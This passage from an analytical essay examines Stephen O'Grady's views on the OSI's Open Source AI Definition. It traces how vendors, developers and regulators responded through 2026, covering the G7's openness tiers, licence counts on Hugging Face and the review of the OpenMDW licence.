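O'Grady ended his post by promising that if the OSI went ahead anyway, he would "personally do everything in my power to help it succeed". The OSI released version 1.0 on 28 October. The index of O'Grady's *tecosystems* shows no post between 22 October 2024 and 6 January 2025, so his verdict concerns the release candidates, and he neither endorsed nor attacked the finished definition on his blog in its first ten weeks. His verdict can reasonably be applied to version 1.0 as well, since Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* (2024) found no material difference between it and the first candidate. The main change came in the second candidate, where the OSI replaced a "detailed" description of the training data with a "complete" one, as it explained in *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC2 is available for comments*.

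The Open Source Initiative's final text has three requirements:

- **Data information:** a complete description of all the training data, held to the same "skilled person" standard as in the summer drafts. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, and say where to get it.
- **Code:** the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data, under OSI-approved licences.
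- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings, under "OSI-approved terms". The OSI avoided the word "licence" here because it didn't know whether weights need one.

The definition requires "Open Source weights" to come with the data information and the code, so a developer who publishes only the weights can't call them open source.

The definition does not contain the FAQ's rule that developers must share the data they can. If a company has kept to itself a dataset it could legally publish, the FAQ requires the company to share it, while the definition only requires a description. Hinds told Gall that the required components include the data "unless it's illegal to distribute", which agrees with the FAQ and goes beyond the definition. Sam Johnston, the developer who had disputed the OSI's vote count, complained to Cassel that the four categories accept "any data, or none". That is a reasonable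 reading of the definition, though not of the FAQ.

The announcement from the Open Source Initiative (2024) added to the confusion. In it, Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla praised the definition and quoted it as referring to "the same or similar data", a phrase from earlier drafts that isn't in version 1.0. O'Grady had predicted that reporters would misunderstand the definition, but he hadn't predicted that its supporters would too.

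In *Open Source When We Say So*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2024) pointed out a different problem with version 1.0, its use of the words "OSI-approved". The OSD never mentions the OSI, so a licence that meets its ten points is open source whether or not the OSI has approved it. But under version 1.0, a developer could release all the data, code and weights under a new licence that lets anyone do anything, and the result would not be open source AI until the OSI approved the licence. Mitchell, like O'Grady, doubted that the OSI had much leverage over companies with so much money at stake.

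Kühn thought the definition failed because it doesn't require that the public be able to reproduce how developers build a system. He blamed the OSI's insistence that some existing system must qualify, which he argued gave too much influence to companies that stood to profit when the OSI declared their systems open source. He wanted the OSI to withdraw the definition and republish it as "recommendations", and he announced that he would run for its board to bring this about.

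Kühn and O'Grady are often listed together as critics, but they would not have accepted the same remedy. A strict data requirement would have met Kühn's main objection, while O'Grady had argued in July that such a requirement would backfire. Kühn didn't rule out open source AI. He wasn't sure that all training data had to be freely licensed, and he expected the best minds in the field to need at least ten years to find out.

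### The missing regulators

Sayeed Choudhury of the OSI's board said at the question session that pending regulation had spurred the OSI on, because officials had started using the term "open-source AI" without defining it. Maffulli told TechCrunch that getting policymakers and developers to agree was a big motivation, according to Slashdot's *We Finally Have an 'Official' Definition For Open Source AI*. Collier had argued the same, and warned that large companies were lobbying for rules that could hurt smaller open source projects. O'Grady quotes Collier's article in "The Narrows Bridge", but only a passage about how hard it is to name things. He doesn't mention regulators in the post.

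O'Grady treats the definition as a response to vendors and asks whether they will obey it. The biggest gap in his argument is that officials who must decide whether a model qualifies for a legal exemption need a definition whatever Meta does. The EU's AI Act exempts some models under a "free and open-source" licence from certain duties, and a new name such as "Public AI" would not have clarified what those words meant.

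It is less clear that the OSI's definition helped regulators much. Choudhury himself called it stable but "not permanent", and Brock told Gall that lawmakers would see a definition that keeps changing as a risk. One participant on the OSI's forum feared that the definition could even do harm, because small developers might lose the exemption if judges came to believe that open source requires extensive documentation of the training data. The OSI's partners had pressed it to hurry so that European regulators wouldn't write their own test, but in 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with its own conditions, which concern the licence, whether the provider makes money from the model, and whether the weights and basic information about the model are public.

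## Whether developers and vendors accepted the definition (2025 and 2026)

O'Grady's first post after the release of version 1.0, RedMonk's *Open Source Discussion Archetypes* (6 January 2025), doesn't mention AI. In it he predicted another fight over open source licensing that year, since every year has one, and sorted the participants by what they stand to gain. Developers want easy access to software and rarely care about the licence. The author of a young project wants as many users as possible and tends to copy the licence of whatever is popular, which twenty years ago meant the GPL and now usually means Apache or MIT. Investors arrive once a project can make money, and the company comes to share their interest in a return. The fourth group, whom O'Grady called conservationists, worry about open source as a whole, and either belong to no single project or can set its needs aside.

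O'Grady is fairly obviously a conservationist himself. He didn't expect his sorting to help anyone win an argument, and people's motives don't show whether they are wrong. But his post suggests that developers would ignore the OSI's definition, people publishing models would copy familiar licences, and companies would release as much as suited their business. By the middle of 2026 he had figures to check this against.

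### The G7's four tiers

On 29 May 2026 the G7's digital ministers approved a paper on how to describe the openness of AI. O'Grady responded four days later in RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026). He judged that adoption of the OSI's definition had been "minimal" and that the industry was no closer to a consensus. In his view, the purists (his new name for the idealists) were right that nobody can independently replicate a model without its training data, and the pragmatists were right that data licensing is complicated and the datasets are impractically large. He thought a single definition could satisfy either group, but not both.

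The G7 paper avoids the choice by treating openness as a spectrum. It defines four tiers based on five components: the weights, the code for running the model, the code for training it, the training data, and any use restrictions. O'Grady sorted the models he was tracking into these tiers.

| Tier | What the developer releases besides the weights and the code to run them | Licence | Models in O'Grady's sample |
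|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Training code and all training data | Open source | 0 |
| Open Source AI | Training code, and training data unless sharing it is legally or technically impossible | Open source | 0 |
| Open Weights AI | Nothing more | Open source | 20 |
| Weights Available AI | Nothing more | Restricts use | 20 |

Another 28 models were closed, which brings the total to 68.

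The tiers are simpler than the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which grades 17 components, but they lose some information. A developer who publishes all the code and data under a licence that forbids one use falls into the same bottom tier as a company that releases only weights.

O'Grady thought the paper implicitly rejected the OSI's definition, because the ministers wrote that the meaning of open source AI "remains contested". The rest of the paper looks much more like an adaptation of that definition. Its glossary requires a complete description of the training data, a list of the publicly available data and a list of the data that third parties can supply, in wording taken almost verbatim from the OSAID. The Open Source Initiative (2026) reported that its staff had spent three months helping to draft and negotiate the paper, and that the criteria "broadly follow" its own.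 The OSI has an interest in describing the result that way, but the glossary supports its description.

The ministers changed the definition in ways that matter to its critics. O'Grady summarised the second tier as one that "may or may not include training data", which makes it sound laxer than it is, because a developer may withhold data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible. The OSI had put a similar rule in its FAQ but left it out of version 1.0 of the OSAID, so the G7 definition is stricter on this point. The paper doesn't explain what counts as technically impossible, so a company that trained on a large part of the web might argue that its dataset is too large to share.

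The paper also drops the requirement that a "skilled person" be able to build an equivalent system. It calls instead for "sufficiently detailed information" and lists what that must contain. An outsider can check a list more easily than judge whether someone could rebuild the system, but a completed list no longer implies that anyone could. The paper defines an open source licence by what it permits, and refers readers to the GNU Project's list of licences as well as the OSI's. This partly answers Mitchell's complaint that version 1.0 made everything depend on the OSI's approval.

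O'Grady's view of the definition's reception is better supported. Nineteen months after the OSI released version 1.0, the G7 ministers still referred to "the absence of commonly accepted definitions" in a paper the OSI helped write. That paper isn't binding, and O'Grady wondered whether the G7 could get anyone to use it and whether governments should be defining the industry's terms at all.

### The missing training code

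O'Grady concluded that the G7 was in effect retiring "open source AI" in favour of "open weights". Two of the tiers still use the older term, but he asked whether a definition matters if no major competitive model can meet it.

He took his sample from RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026), a survey he had published on 15 May, and added a few models. The survey compared models on six benchmarks, chosen because scores were available for many models over a reasonable period. He left out OLMo and Pythia, which come with their data and code, because they "aren't particularly competitive", so the zeros describe only leading models. Adding those two would give two out of 42 downloadable models, which would hardly change his picture of the market. But a researcher who wants to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data needs OLMo more than a stronger model with undisclosed data, and for that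 purpose the definition identifies the right systems.

In O'Grady's account, the leading models from IBM, DeepSeek and Meta all fail the definition's requirement for full training code. IBM publishes detailed documentation of how it trains its Granite models, but not the training code. DeepSeek has released some of its training code. Meta has released scripts for fine-tuning Llama, whose licence would rule it out anyway. The OSI's compromise on training data, which people had fought over for most of 2024, therefore made no difference to the companies that came closest to meeting the definition. They would have been excluded even if it had required the full training code and ignored the data.

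O'Grady's vocabulary also changed between the survey and the June post. In May he called a model "fully open" if it had an OSI-approved licence, and "open weight" if its licence restricted use, as Llama's does. He described this use of "open weight" as an emerging industry consensus. Eighteen days later he followed the G7's usage, so the models he had called fully open became "open weights" and Llama became "weights available". He recommended "open weights" as more descriptive than the term it would replace. People can tell from it which part of the model they get, but evidently not what they may do with it.

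In the May survey, O'Grady saw effectively no performance advantage in models with restrictive licences, which weakens the case for those licences. On HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, a Granite model with 30 billion parameters matched a Llama model with 405 billion. The Llama model was about two years older, so the comparison reveals little about the effect of a licence. It does show that customers can insist on an OSI-approved licence without settling for a worse model.

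### Licences on Hugging Face

The best evidence on developers in general comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. O'Grady scanned about 2.9 million models there for RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (12 May 2026) and found that almost 70% had no licence. More than two thirds of the rest had an OSI-approved licence, or roughly a fifth of all models on the site. Apache was by far the most common licence, about two and a half times as common as MIT. He would have expected this from authors who copy the licences of popular projects.

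Some of those labels are wrong. O'Grady mentioned models that people had trained using Llama and then released under Apache without the right to do so. The totals also count every upload equally, however obscure. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from the site.

The OSI's own evidence of uptake comes from the ten most-used models in a Mozilla report. It found that half had an OSI-approved licence, the same proportion as among O'Grady's 40 downloadable models. The OSI added that this doesn't mean they meet the OSAID, and it named no popular model that does. It also reported in an October 2025 talk, *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, that custom licences were becoming more popular and that many of them restricted use.

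Developers and some vendors have accepted the OSI's software licences, most of which are far older than its AI definition. O'Grady was happy about this, though he repeated in the same post that open source "should not be applied to AI". The two views are compatible if he objects only to the label. A licence with well-known terms is useful on a set of weights whether or not anyone calls the model open source, and the G7's third tier describes that combination.

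O'Grady had earlier feared that a compromised AI definition would also weaken the OSD. In RedMonk's *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026), which covers ordinary software, he found that licences that make source code public but restrict its use were still too rare to measure reliably, and weren't growing. Elastic and Redis, two database companies that had adopted such licences, had gone back to an OSI-approved one. These findings show no sign of the damage he had expected, although a count of licences wouldn't necessarily reveal a loss of trust in the OSI.

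By May 2026, O'Grady was worried that defenders of the term "open source" were gradually retiring, and he couldn't see who would replace them. In RedMonk's *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026), he observed that many developers can't remember a time before open source dominated, and that some answer a defence of the term with "OK, boomer".

### O'Grady's change of mind on strict definitions

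O'Grady ended his G7 post by recalling that pragmatists used to warn that nobody would use a definition that was too strict. "The mistake all along," he wrote, "may have been assuming that that was a bad thing." The post doesn't mention that he had given the same warning in July 2024, when he feared that if hardly any model could meet the definition, vendors would give up on it and the term "open source" would suffer.

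O'Grady's October 2024 proposal of a separate name explains most of the change. If "open weights" becomes a respectable label, vendors that can't meet a strict standard have an accurate name for their models, and "open source AI" can go nearly unused without harming trust in open source software. He said this might be the "best possible outcome".

It requires vendors to use the new label, and the early signs are mixed. O'Grady noted that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had released one under a "Modified MIT License" that, because of its modifications, is neither MIT nor open source. Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark model closed in the spring of 2026, and O'Grady quotes a description of the model as "not suitable for open sourcing". People in the industry evidently still say "open source" when they mean that anyone can download the weights.

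If O'Grady's new view is right and a definition can exclude nearly every leading model without doing harm, the main practical argument against requiring the training data disappears, though he doesn't draw that conclusion. The OSI could have required the data, as the purists wanted, without losing any leading vendor, since by his count it has none to lose. The requirement would instead have excluded developers like the hospital in the OSI's example, which can publish everything except its patients' X-rays.

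### Vendors' changing terms

On 3 September, O'Grady reported in RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* that 51% of the 96 models he was tracking were open in some way. The figure had been 59% in June, but he had added 28 models since then, so the drop may be due more to the change in his sample than to a change in the industry. He didn't divide the 51% into the G7's tiers.

O'Grady paid more attention to vendors that kept changing their terms. OpenAI eventually released the weights of GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed, and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025. Meta moved from Llama to the closed Muse Spark, which it promised to open but had not opened when he wrote. Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a more restrictive licence than K2. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the Apache licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version.

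O'Grady attributed these shifts to money. He called open weights "a tactic, not a business model". NVIDIA can afford to give models away because they help it sell chips, and IBM can because it sells consulting and software alongside them. Start-ups that depend on venture capital lack that other revenue. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." None of the decisions O'Grady described seems to have depended on what the OSI or anyone else counts as open source, which is roughly what one would expect from his January 2025 account of commercial vendors.

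### Copyright in weights and the OpenMDW licence

All but the lowest of the G7's tiers require an open source licence. O'Grady pointed out in September that there may be no copyright in model weights to license, because the law hasn't settled whether copyright covers them. He said this is why companies that object to distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, usually accuse competitors of breaking their terms of service rather than infringing their copyright.

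The uncertainty probably matters less for permissive licences than he implied. If nobody owns rights in a model's weights, anyone may use them, which is all that someone who downloads a model under the Apache licence wants. Vendors such as Meta have more to lose, because without copyright they would have to enforce their restrictions as contract terms.

The Linux Foundation had written a licence to address this problem. OpenMDW permits use of a model and everything that comes with it under "all copyright, patent, database, and trade secret rights", so it works whichever of those rights apply. Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, submitted version 1.1 to the OSI on the Foundation's behalf on 13 August. The Open Source Initiative (2025) did not report receiving its first "serious" open source AI licence, ModelGo, until December 2025, almost fourteen months after it released its definition.

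Developers had already released models under OpenMDW. Dolan listed 19 from NVIDIA, six from Arcee AI and the Laguna S 2.1 models from Poolside, whose chief executive had compared releasing only the weights to releasing an .exe file. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026) reports that by the end of August the project had counted 48 models and groups of releases from 12 groups of publishers. The licence covers whatever a developer chooses to release and doesn't require training data or code, so even with the OSI's approval, a model under OpenMDW could be no more than open weights.

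Reviewers objected mainly to a clause that ends all of a user's rights if the user sues anyone for patent or copyright infringement over the model. The Apache licence has a similar clause, but only for patents. The extension to copyright was the one substantive change from version 1.0, and it could matter a good deal for AI. A newspaper that found its articles in a model's training data and sued for copyright infringement over the model would lose its licence to use it. Simon (2026), who took part in the review in a private capacity, argued that such a licence "cannot assure software freedom". Dolan replied that the OSI had already approved a comparable clause in a licence from the library organisation OCLC.

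McCoy Smith, whom Fontana (2026) quotes in the same review discussion, explained that the OSI judges licences designed for AI against both the OSD and the OSAID. One reviewer, whom Colagioia (2026) quotes, admitted that nobody yet knows which legal regime, if any, might protect models.

The Open Source Initiative's *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026) shows 102 messages on the list by the end of the month, and O'Grady thought the objections might prevent the licence's approval. Duane O'Brien, the OSI's new executive director, had encouraged the Linux Foundation to submit it. In the OSI's *Linux's 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier* (2026), he told members on 16 September that the OSI still needed to understand whether the licences and processes it had used for software "will serve us as we think about Models and AI Systems".
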